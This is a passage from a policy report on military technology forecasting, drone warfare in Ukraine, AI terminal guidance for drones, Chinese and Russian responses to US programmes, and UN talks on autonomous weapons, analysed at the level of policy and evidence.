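| Submerged submarines that can shoot down aircraft | Tested, but hardly any navy has adopted it |
| Tank armour that stops both main types of anti-tank weapon | Partly. Armour improved, but drones can strike where it is thin |
| A leak-proof missile defence | No |
| A surprise from fields where Soviet spending was unusually large | Yes in biological weapons, but not in most of the other fields he listed |

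On this count, three of the ten came true, four came partly true and three did not. Heilmeier gave no dates or probabilities and only asked readers to "ponder the consequences", so it is hard to say he was wrong about anything. His fifth area describes an autonomous weapon almost exactly. DARPA has therefore known of the idea for fifty years, but a planner could not have learned from the list when such weapons would matter or what they would look like.

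The list also leaves out cyberattacks, roadside bombs and large numbers of cheap drones. Remotely piloted aircraft, the type of weapon that now causes most of the casualties in Ukraine, were already so familiar in 1976 that Heilmeier mentioned them only as the model for his undersea craft.

### Scoring the forecasts of the 1990s

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a research centre's report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and fully tested the system, put it on sale or begun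 to use it, even experimentally.

The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in direct view, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50. The high score for information forecasts is fairly encouraging for predicting autonomous weapons, because the hardest part of such a weapon is recognising a target, which is an information problem.

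Some of the forecasts were easy, however, such as that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than before. The test was also lenient about timing, since a system forecast for 2020 counted as a success even if it had appeared in 1999. Kott and Perconti cite a stricter study by Fye and colleagues, in which an event had to happen close to the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010, for example, succeeded only if the event came between 2004 and 2016. By that standard, only 14 per cent of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead came true. Forecasters do worst at predicting dates, which planners need to know when deciding whether to hurry.

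Kott and Perconti's score also leaves out technologies the forecasters failed to mention. Counting partial scores, about 62 of the 81 forecasts came true. Suppose another 62 important technologies arrived that nobody had forecast. The forecasters would then have foreseen only half of what mattered, but their score would still be 0.76. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and write that a missed technology is as serious as a false alarm. They had some interest in the result, because both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory and concluded that such forecasts can guide research spending.

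Three of the five sources predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. The 1996 magazine article predicted that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to look several hundred yards ahead. The general idea had therefore been in print for a quarter of a century when drones transformed the war in Ukraine.

### Choosing which warnings to act on

People may not act on a published forecast. The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2009) observes that reviews held after a surprise almost always find someone who had warned of it. The Board's main complaint was that the Pentagon had no good way to decide which warnings to act on. The Board's own short list of surprises the country should see coming left out drones.

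Langan Riekhof and Lin add that new uses of a technology may now be harder to foresee than the technology itself, because scientific papers, patents and commercial activity give plenty of notice of inventions. They point to the quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone that a weapons laboratory would have missed if it watched only other weapons laboratories, because companies sold it for hobby flying and aerial photography. Soldiers in Ukraine used it to direct artillery and drop grenades, which gave small units some air power of their own.

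Even this new use came with a warning. Islamic State fighters had dropped grenades from hobby drones on Iraqi troops around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and the Iraqis had American advisers with them. But nobody seems to have foreseen the scale. An army could know that a quadcopter can carry a grenade without expecting its enemy to build millions of drones a year.

### How piloted drones took over in Ukraine

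The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which often costs a few hundred dollars. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and flies the drone into the target. Soldiers can fit the same frame with an explosive charge, a bomb release, sensors or a radio relay.

Production grew extraordinarily fast. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. At the start of the full-scale war, artillery caused about 80 per cent of casualties, Euromaidan Press reports. Drones have since taken its place:

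| Period | Drones' share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Under 10% | Casualties |
| 2025 | Up to 80% | Casualties |
| September 2026 | About 70% | Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded |
| September 2026 | Over 95% | Ukrainian strikes on the battlefield |

The first two figures come from the French Institute of International Relations, as reported in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The third comes from Ukrainian military data in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The last is a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, reported in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). His figure is higher partly because many strikes hit equipment or miss people.

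The Ukrainian figures need some caution. Ukraine records each hit on video and has a separate organisation check it, but units have a reason to overstate their hits because they earn points for confirmed ones and can exchange them for more drones and other equipment. Latvian intelligence, which doesn't benefit from the points, reached a similar estimate of 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026).

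Drones have changed how both armies fight in Ukraine. They can attack almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks for assaults. But most of these drones are piloted. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, and people steered every machine remotely. The heavy losses in Ukraine therefore show what large numbers of cheap drones can do, and are only indirect evidence of what an autonomous weapon would do.

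### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

An FPV drone depends on a radio link, which a jammer can block with noise. The pilot then loses the picture, the controls or both, often just before the drone reaches its target, because the target may carry its own jammer. A Ukrainian official said in the summer of 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Other estimates are lower.

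Engineers responded by moving the last part of the job onto the drone:

1. The pilot flies towards the target as before, while the radio link still works.
2. The pilot picks out a target on the screen and locks the drone's software onto it.
3. A small computer on the drone keeps finding the target in the camera's picture and steers towards it.
4. If the jammer then cuts the link, the drone carries on by itself.

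UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes an AI module that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. In 1976 Heilmeier hoped that artificial intelligence and tightly packed circuits would produce "really smart sensors", and fifty years later they cost about $100.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimates that self-guidance software raised drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs on average fewer than one and a half drones per hit, down from nearly seven. New operators can learn to use the self-guided drones in half an hour to a day. However, the study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have reason to praise their products. It also reports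 that Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to strike within a reasonable distance of the target rather than at an exact point.

National totals suggest that the average drone did much worse. President Zelensky said that drones hit 819,737 Russian targets in 2025, which is one hit for every five or six of the 4.5 million FPV drones built. The comparison is crude, since many drones never flew, some dropped bombs and returned, and some targets needed several hits. But if guided drones hit three times out of four, most drones in 2025 were probably not guided.

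Even so, AI guidance has spread quickly. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Trench Art reports that the software reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot said that without the software his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

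Under the Pentagon's definition, these drones are semi-autonomous because a person still chooses the target. Ukraine moved towards autonomy mainly because of Russian jamming, and would have had the same reason even if Russia had no autonomous weapons. Letting the drones choose their own targets is a smaller step than it looks, because software that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it could also search for one. A commander whose drones keep losing contact before they find a target will be tempted to allow this.

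### How long a lead lasts

A rival can copy a new drone's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS. Encrypted software takes longer to copy, and Ukrainian engineers count on that to preserve their lead. A rival can also catch up without copying, by changing its tactics, using decoys and camouflage to fool the camera, or finding another way past the jamming. Ukraine, for example, uses drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes others that navigate by recognising landmarks.

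The overall advantage has also changed hands. Hirado.hu reports that the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, judged that the drone war had turned in Russia's favour from late 2024. In January 2026 Russia began fitting large numbers of drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which extended their range and endangered Ukrainian supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. By April the Institute for the Study of War credited drones with giving Ukraine the advantage, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones*. In June the British analyst Jack Watling wrote that Ukraine's gains had turned the tide, according to The New York Times' *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (2026). These are broad judgements about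 a war in which much else was changing, but they suggest that a lead lasts for months rather than years.

A delay of a few months can still lead to many deaths. Ukraine counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded by its drones between January and late October 2026, or about 30,000 a month. If a new countermeasure would have prevented a tenth of those losses, each month's delay in fielding it led to about 3,000 more Russian casualties. Nobody has measured the effect of any particular delay, but the losses are large enough that even a modest improvement is worth having early.

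The losses have not been decisive, though. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones make the fighting more dynamic but a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely. Ukraine's most spectacular surprise came on 1 June 2025, when drones that agents had smuggled into Russia on trucks destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, including some of Russia's most advanced bombers. Russia kept fighting despite the damage, which IEEE Spectrum puts at $2 billion to $7 billion.

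Ukraine built most of its drone industry during the war, which counts against Heilmeier's claim that the first battle may be the last and leave no time to mobilise industry. Ukraine had land to fall back on and allies to supply it, and the defender in a war over an island might have far less time. But the claim cannot be assumed to hold for every war, and a country that has time to mobilise can survive a surprise much more easily.

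It is also unclear how well a matching weapon protects its owner. Russia and Ukraine both have drones by the million, and drones cause most of the casualties on both sides. A Ukrainian brigade without drones would probably lose its positions, so they are well worth having. But they don't stop Russian drones from killing the brigade's soldiers. Stopping those drones takes jammers, interceptors and changes in tactics. In the earlier decision model, the loss that remains when both sides have the weapon is therefore high.

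Fighting also spreads drone skills. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that members of Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022.

### The war with Iran

The American war with Iran, which began in early 2026, is a better test of how much surprise harms the United States. By the end of September, Iran had used cheap drones to kill American troops, and American forces had fired hundreds of expensive interceptors at its drones and missiles. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reports that manufacturers will need at least three years to replace stocks of key weapons. Bowman's (2026) *Hegseth speech leans on culture war flashpoints* reports that senior officers have said Iranian attacks on bases such as the one in Bahrain will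 keep American forces from returning soon.

The harm was serious, but the technology was already known. Russia had been launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities since 2022, so the Pentagon had more than three years to watch how they worked. A typical Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, which makes it a cheap, slow missile rather than a weapon that chooses among targets. American forces lacked a cheap way to shoot down large numbers of them, and an American autonomous weapon for attack would not have provided it. Ukraine had developed such a defense out of necessity, and Zelensky says that Ukrainian specialists have been shooting down Shaheds in the Middle East.

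### "Caught flat-footed"

In November 2026 Emil Michael, who oversees DARPA, told a technology conference in California that the United States had been "caught flat-footed by the drone warfare in Ukraine and Russia", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. He said the country had been unprepared because "we just didn't imagine it", and that he wanted to make sure it was imagining the next fight.

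The war in Ukraine seems to be weak evidence for more early research. Americans had imagined armed drones, including swarms, in the 1990s. By 2019 DARPA, which exists to imagine the next fight, had flown drones that worked together under jamming, and American companies were making small attack drones before Russia's full-scale invasion. By Michael's own account, the Ukrainians "invented what they actually needed because we didn't have it", and they did so largely with commercial parts and openly available software.

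The gap Michael rightly identifies at the Pentagon was in purchasing and training rather than imagination. The Pentagon had not decided to buy cheap drones, or cheap defences against them, in large numbers, and had not trained most of its troops to fight with either. Some of its decisions still move it away from drone warfare. The Army recently ordered a specialist drone unit in Europe to go back to being an ordinary infantry battalion, and members of Congress from both parties have asked why.

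His figures also show how fast a country can recover once it decides to. He said the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has about 500,000 in stock. The comparison favors his department because it sets production against a stockpile, and 500,000 drones is only about three weeks of Ukraine's expected output for 2026. Even so, a country that was caught unprepared built up a large stock within two years and, like a fast follower, let other armies find out first what worked.

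Early research might have helped in one respect. The research needed to put jam-resistant guidance on cheap drones existed in 2021, but nobody had asked for the product. If the Pentagon had built it then, Ukraine could have had it two or three years sooner.

### Flexibility instead of prediction

Meir Finkel, an Israeli general and military scholar, proposed a different remedy in his 2011 book *On Flexibility*. He argued that armies will always fail to predict some surprises, so they should prepare to recover from them quickly. That requires a doctrine that allows dissent and more than one way of fighting, as well as varied equipment that engineers can alter. Commanders need practice in improvising, and the army needs a way to share one unit's lessons quickly with all the others.

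One of Finkel's cases is the Sagger, the anti-tank missile that surprised Israeli tank crews in 1973. A soldier had to steer it by joystick all the way to the target. Within days, and without new technology, crews learned to watch for the launch, fire towards the operator and keep moving, so that he lost control or missed. Half a century later, jammers exploit the same weakness in FPV drones by attacking the link to the human pilot. Finkel also wrote about Germany's recovery from British radar-jamming foil, which took longer.

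Ukraine's drone forces have much of what Finkel recommended. Companies train small AI models on small sets of battlefield images so they can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. The points system directs equipment to the units that use it best. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian troops have begun to develop new ways of combining infantry, armour and drones in an attack. Hegseth drew a similar conclusion in September 2026, saying Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" rather than one type of drone.

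The National Academies gave the US Army much the same advice in 2026. Their report says that preventing surprise takes much more than accurate prediction, and depends on being flexible enough to absorb the shock and carry on. But it also contains the best argument against relying on flexibility alone. An army cannot improvise a sensor during a war if nobody understands the physics. Ukrainian soldiers who strapped explosives to commercial drones were using materials, controls and communications that other people had spent decades developing. Similarly, scientists were looking for materials that detect infrared light in the 1940s, but practical night-vision cameras took decades more scientific and engineering work.

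The reply is sound, but it supports research into broadly useful technology. Better batteries, sensors, radios and image recognition would help a military recover from many different surprises, including ones nobody has predicted. A programme to build the one weapon a rival is expected to field helps only if the prediction is right. Heilmeier had made a related point about the English longbow, judging the victory at Crécy in 1346 to be 90 per cent tactics and 10 per cent technology. Hegseth named Project Agincourt, which is preparing the new drone command, after another longbow victory.

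Flexibility has limits that more research would not remove. A military can adapt only if enough of its force survives to learn, which a nuclear attack or the sudden loss of most satellites might prevent. Even then, soldiers die while it adapts. Improvisation also cannot fix some shortages, as the three-year wait for interceptors shows. A military therefore needs stocks of the things that take longest to make, whatever it forecasts.

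### Project Meridian

The Pentagon is trying prediction again. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the technology that American forces will need in future wars. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reports that the study's directors are Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. They must deliver a public report with a classified annex by 28 January 2027. In his memo, Hegseth expects five technologies to change war (robotics, biotechnology, directed energy, autonomy and artificial intelligence) and asks how the Pentagon could begin to develop, test and field the resulting weapons.

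The past record suggests that the study's forecasts will be more accurate in some of these fields than in others. Forecasters in the 1990s did well on sensing and information, which is encouraging for the study's forecasts about autonomy, but they did badly on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The study may also miss new ways of using familiar machines, which produced the biggest surprises in Ukraine, since Hegseth said it was "not about developing new strategies or new policies". Two of its three directors run or helped to found companies that sell to the Pentagon. They know the technology well, but they could also profit from what they recommend.

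The memo has already made some of the choice that the Defense Science Board considered the hardest part, because it names the fields in advance. The study could still improve on its predecessors by attaching a date and a probability to each forecast, so that others could check it later. Hegseth's request to identify the "capabilities we must master" is too vague to score, as was Heilmeier's request to ponder the consequences.

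## How China and Russia responded, and what talks have achieved

People in Beijing and Moscow will read Project Meridian's public report. Chinese officers closely studied the last big American plan of this kind, the Third Offset, which Robert Work built around AI and autonomy. Their articles are some of the best public evidence on whether American programmes provoke rivals, because they describe what the officers feared and how they wanted to respond.

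### What Chinese officers made of the Third Offset

Chinese newspapers and journals had published hundreds of papers on the strategy by early 2017, according to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017). Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, found three views in them. Some analysts thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into a competition that favoured the United States. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weaknesses. A third group took it at face value, as an attempt to stay ahead and protect American allies. Fan himself saw it as a product of American anxiety about decline.

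Of the planners who hold these views, one who suspects a hoax need not do anything, while one who suspects a trap should refuse to compete on American terms. Fan expected something close to refusal. He wrote that China had seen what an earlier offset strategy did to the Soviet economy, and would develop the technologies it needed most instead of matching American programmes one by one. But he expected China to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, uncrewed systems and undersea warfare, all of which overlap with his own description of the American plan. He was also writing for a University of California project that the US Army helped to fund, so he may have chosen a reassuring tone for American readers.

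Articles for Chinese readers were less calm in tone. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, Kania (2017) drew on Chinese-language articles, plans and patents. She found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, feared a "technological surprise attack" if it did not keep pace with American innovation. DARPA was founded on the same argument, with the Soviet Union as the rival. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the PLA's science and technology commission, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted".

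Chinese officers also borrowed from American projects. Several articles analysed Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the 2000s to build software that would suggest courses of action to a commander and predict their results. Chinese writers adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who makes each decision, and one "on the loop", who supervises. The distinction also appears in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones at once. Because Deep Green was a planning aid, the PLA's interest in it is poor evidence that the PLA planned to build weapons that choose their own targets.

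Robert Work had suggested that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation. Elsa Kania's evidence is mixed. PLA commanders tend to distrust subordinates and give orders directly to units far below them. They might welcome machines that let them bypass those subordinates, or they might be just as reluctant to give machines authority. Some Chinese writers discussed a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human decisions, but Kania thought full autonomy was unlikely soon.

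The PLA had no formal AI strategy when she wrote, and she warned that its services might use the idea of intelligentised warfare, in which AI is decisive, to compete for funding. An alarming article by a Chinese colonel therefore warrants the same caution as a DARPA director's testimony on a budget request.

### Older and broader causes

The Third Offset was one of several influences on Chinese military AI, and their order helps to separate them.

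| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | China begins a national high-technology programme, which later supports AI research |
| 1991 | American precision weapons defeat Iraq's army in the Gulf War |
| November 2014 | The Pentagon announces what becomes the Third Offset |
| 2015 | A Chinese general calls "intelligentisation" the newest stage of the country's information revolution |
| January 2016 | The PLA's newspaper announces the dawn of an intelligentised military revolution |
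| Spring 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go |
| July 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |

The Gulf War set the direction of China's military reforms. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, explains that China's modernisation goals assumed it would need to cope with the kind of precision warfare the United States had demonstrated in 1991. In 2016 China was still catching up with that earlier generation of technology, including stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. The Gulf War is therefore an alternative explanation to the Third Offset for China's reforms, but it is also a case of American weapons causing a rival to arm. Similarly, the scientists who proposed the 1986 programme were worried about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

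AlphaGo is different because no military was involved, so cancelling every Pentagon autonomy programme would not have prevented it. Kania found that the match influenced the PLA's thinking about AI more than any war did. PLA officers held high-level seminars on it, and one commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

But the discussion began before AlphaGo. *数字化*, a shorter essay by Kania in The Strategy Bridge, cites the general's 2015 article and the newspaper article of January 2016, published weeks before the match. It presents the newspaper article as an example of how the Third Offset influenced Chinese thinking. Most likely, the American plan helped to focus the PLA's attention on AI, and AlphaGo then persuaded senior leaders that the technology worked.

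By 2015 the chief executive of Baidu, a Chinese internet company, was calling for a national "China Brain" programme for AI, and firms like his stood to gain from public money. The state also wanted AI for factories, economic growth and surveillance of its citizens.

China would probably have pursued military AI in general even without the American plan. The plan seems to have affected the timing and choice of projects more than the basic decision, much as American work on the hydrogen bomb affected the Soviet programme. This is less clear for weapons that select their own targets. China's large AI industry made such weapons easier to build, but no published Chinese document shows when or why leaders decided to build them.

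### Copies of DARPA

China and Russia also imitated DARPA itself. Russia set up its Foundation for Advanced Research Projects in October 2012, and its backers openly compared it with DARPA. It has funded a humanoid robot, which flew to the International Space Station in 2019, and an armed uncrewed ground vehicle called Marker, but neither has made much difference in Ukraine.

Kania identifies two Chinese bodies, the science and technology commission that Liu led and a new committee that guides military research, as an attempt at something roughly like DARPA. They oversee "military-civil fusion", a national policy of sharing research, people and equipment between the military and civilian industry. A high-level commission that coordinates ministries and armed services may struggle to start and stop projects as quickly as DARPA's programme managers do.

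Russia founded its agency two years before the Third Offset, so it was copying a successful institution, not responding to the plan. Each new agency employs people to imagine what the others might build. If they follow Handel's rule and assume that a rival knows as much as they do, each agency's work gives the others a reason to continue.

### Russia's 30 per cent target

In 2014, according to The Indian Express, Russian military planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. Other versions of the target also counted remotely controlled machines, which makes them much less ambitious.

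In 2018 Russia tried out the Uran-9, an armed uncrewed vehicle, in Syria, where it lost its control signal and missed targets. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, so Russia may well have passed 30 per cent if remotely piloted machines count. It was far below that figure if only weapons that choose their own targets count, even if the V2U drone is one of them.

An American planner who had treated the target as a forecast would have prepared for robot tanks. Russia's large robotic force turned out to be cheap flying drones, and it grew because of events in the war, including Ukraine's success with similar machines. Like Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, the announcement reflected what Russian officials wanted others to believe, or hoped for themselves, rather than what factories would deliver.

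Russia has nevertheless moved towards autonomy. The Indian Express carried a New York Times report in which two American officials said Russia was building versions of its Lancet drone that can circle and pick their own targets. They also said China was developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input.

### The Beijing parade and the American answer

The clearest case of one country's military display speeding up another's production is the Beijing parade of September 2025. Anduril, an American company, started making its drone early after the parade, and a defence official told reporters that this was part of an effort to close the gap with China. There is no comparable statement about Chinese decisions, only articles by officers and academics.

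The speed-up was small, but Pentagon officials had reacted to very limited evidence. A parade can show that a country has built several types of aircraft, but not how well they fly in combat, how many more exist or how autonomous they are. The Soviet flypast of 1955 misled observers even about numbers. Intelligence officers also watch factories and arms sales, which provide better evidence about production but no better evidence about software.

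At a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, which was evidence that it could coordinate a swarm. A separate, animated film showed the drones destroying a missile launcher, but this was evidence only of what the supplier hoped to sell.

Flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together was also one of the five parts of Work's plan. In a spiral, the United States would describe a new type of force, China would parade one ten years later, and the United States would hurry to produce its own. The sequence of events fits this model but doesn't prove it, because China had other reasons to want such aircraft, including the distances over which it might have to fight in the Pacific.

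Palmer Luckey, co-founder of Anduril, which sells AI weapons, said in February 2026 that Russia, China and the United States were all building such weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The comparison to nuclear deterrence is weak, because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation that nobody can stop, and a drone that accompanies a fighter jet poses no threat on that scale.

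### How published research reached Unitree

American research can also help a rival without alarming it. In August 2026 Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, traced the designs of Unitree, a Chinese company that dominates the world market for four-legged robots, to work that the US military had funded. The technology travelled in several steps:

1. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army Research Laboratory funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to work on robots.
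2. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearboxes from a walking robot and put motors in its legs, which helped it sense the ground and respond. They built on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that DARPA had funded.
3. Wang Xingxing, a student in Shanghai, cited both groups in his 2016 master's thesis. He mentioned defence among the possible uses, and founded Unitree around the same time.
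4. In 2019 the MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small robot that could do backflips. One of its designers, Ben Katz, had already published a thesis describing its actuators, the units that move the legs. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies.
5. Unitree turned the design into a product. Katz says the dimensions of its Go series match Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". The Go2, launched in 2023, costs $1,600.

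The researchers had published their findings to help the field advance, so nothing was stolen. Unitree says it developed its motors and other main parts independently. Joao Ramos, who worked in the MIT laboratory, said the company copied Mini Cheetah's shape and structure but deserves the credit for making it work in mass production.

Chinese state television has shown Unitree's Go2 robot dog alongside troops, and a larger Unitree robot firing a rifle. Unitree says its robots are for civilians, and in 2022 it signed a pledge not to arm them. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies. The case is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because the American research was on teaching robots to walk rather than to choose targets, and neither country has yet used armed robot dogs widely in battle.

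Manufacturing made the biggest difference. Unitree sold more than 18,000 robot dogs in 2025. Ghost Robotics, which one of the Pennsylvania researchers founded based on the same work, has shipped about 1,000, Martina reports. Its robots sell for more than $165,000, roughly a hundred times the price of Unitree's Go2. This comparison overstates Unitree's price advantage because Ghost's robots can work in much harsher conditions, but even Unitree's larger B series costs less than $100,000.

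### Secrecy and open science

Secrecy would have slowed Unitree down, though nobody can say by how much. Wang would have lacked one of the papers he relied on, and Katz's imitators would have had no instructions to follow. Secrecy would also have harmed the United States considerably. Universities would have had trouble involving foreign students, other American laboratories could not have built on the results, and Ghost Robotics might never have existed. Katz decided not to manufacture his actuators because he thought there was no market, so keeping his design secret would not have produced an American product either.

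The United States has also benefited from Chinese robotics. Katz says robotics has advanced a lot because Chinese factories made actuators easy to buy. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reports that Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia bought Unitree machines for research. In 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two Unitree Go2s because it could not find enough satisfactory American robots, and the Marines tested a rocket launcher on an older model. Such purchases may now decline because American regulators banned imports of future foreign-made models in July 2026.

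None of the American robotics researchers Martina interviewed wanted to keep such work secret. They have a professional interest in publishing, but their argument for openness is reasonable for general technology such as walking, batteries and motors. It is much weaker for software that recognises a particular tank or finds a way past jamming. Such software has few civilian uses and takes longer to copy than hardware, and publishing it would show an enemy how to deceive it.

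Publishing research results also weakens part of the case for funding the work first. If a graduate student abroad can read the results and start a company, the agency that funded the work cannot count on a long lead. DARPA can still learn how the technology works, which was Heilmeier's original reason for early research, but a first-mover advantage also requires factories and a customer.

### Twelve years of talks at the United Nations

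Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons thought to be indiscriminate or to cause excessive injury. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote but cannot impose a treaty, so its votes are useful mainly as a record of where governments stand.

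| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia against, China abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia against |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | United States and Russia against, China abstained |

The first row comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the second from Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) and the third from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Support has hardly changed in three years, but the resolutions have become more demanding, from expressing concern and requesting a report in 2023 to urging states to negotiate rules in 2026. The United States did not vote against the first two resolutions but voted against the third, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea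 and Belarus.

In Geneva, a group of government experts spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Definitions had held up the talks for years but proved manageable. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the Pentagon's wording. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, with the United States and Russia agreeing.

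According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening the consensus report. It still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But the final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A treaty on those terms would mainly govern how armies use autonomous weapons. It would leave DARPA and its foreign counterparts free to research them, and would do little to reassure a planner who fears what a rival is building.

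### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. No other state supported the demand. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russia using much the same tactic two years earlier.

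The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) includes criticism from campaigner Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, who told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

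Russia and the United States both resisted a binding treaty. Diplomats said Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report.

*Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian account of a Newsweek article, summarises a paper that sets out the American case. The paper argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it. It adds that autonomy used properly can reduce the danger to civilians, and that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. The last point is less persuasive because Washington proposed spending five years on those non-binding rules, while campaigners wanted a treaty negotiated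 in one year.

China's position is the least clear of the three. It abstained in October, but Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by Excélsior, calls this a calculated ambiguity, since China favours a binding treaty only "when conditions have matured". In a 2018 paper for the talks, China defined the weapons it might ban very narrowly, as those that nobody can stop once they start and that also learn in ways people do not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict China very little.

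The positions of France and Germany are also unclear. IBTimes UK counts both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, whereas Antena 3 lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. The reports may differ because governments can support negotiations in principle and still oppose a particular text.

### Washington and Beijing on human control

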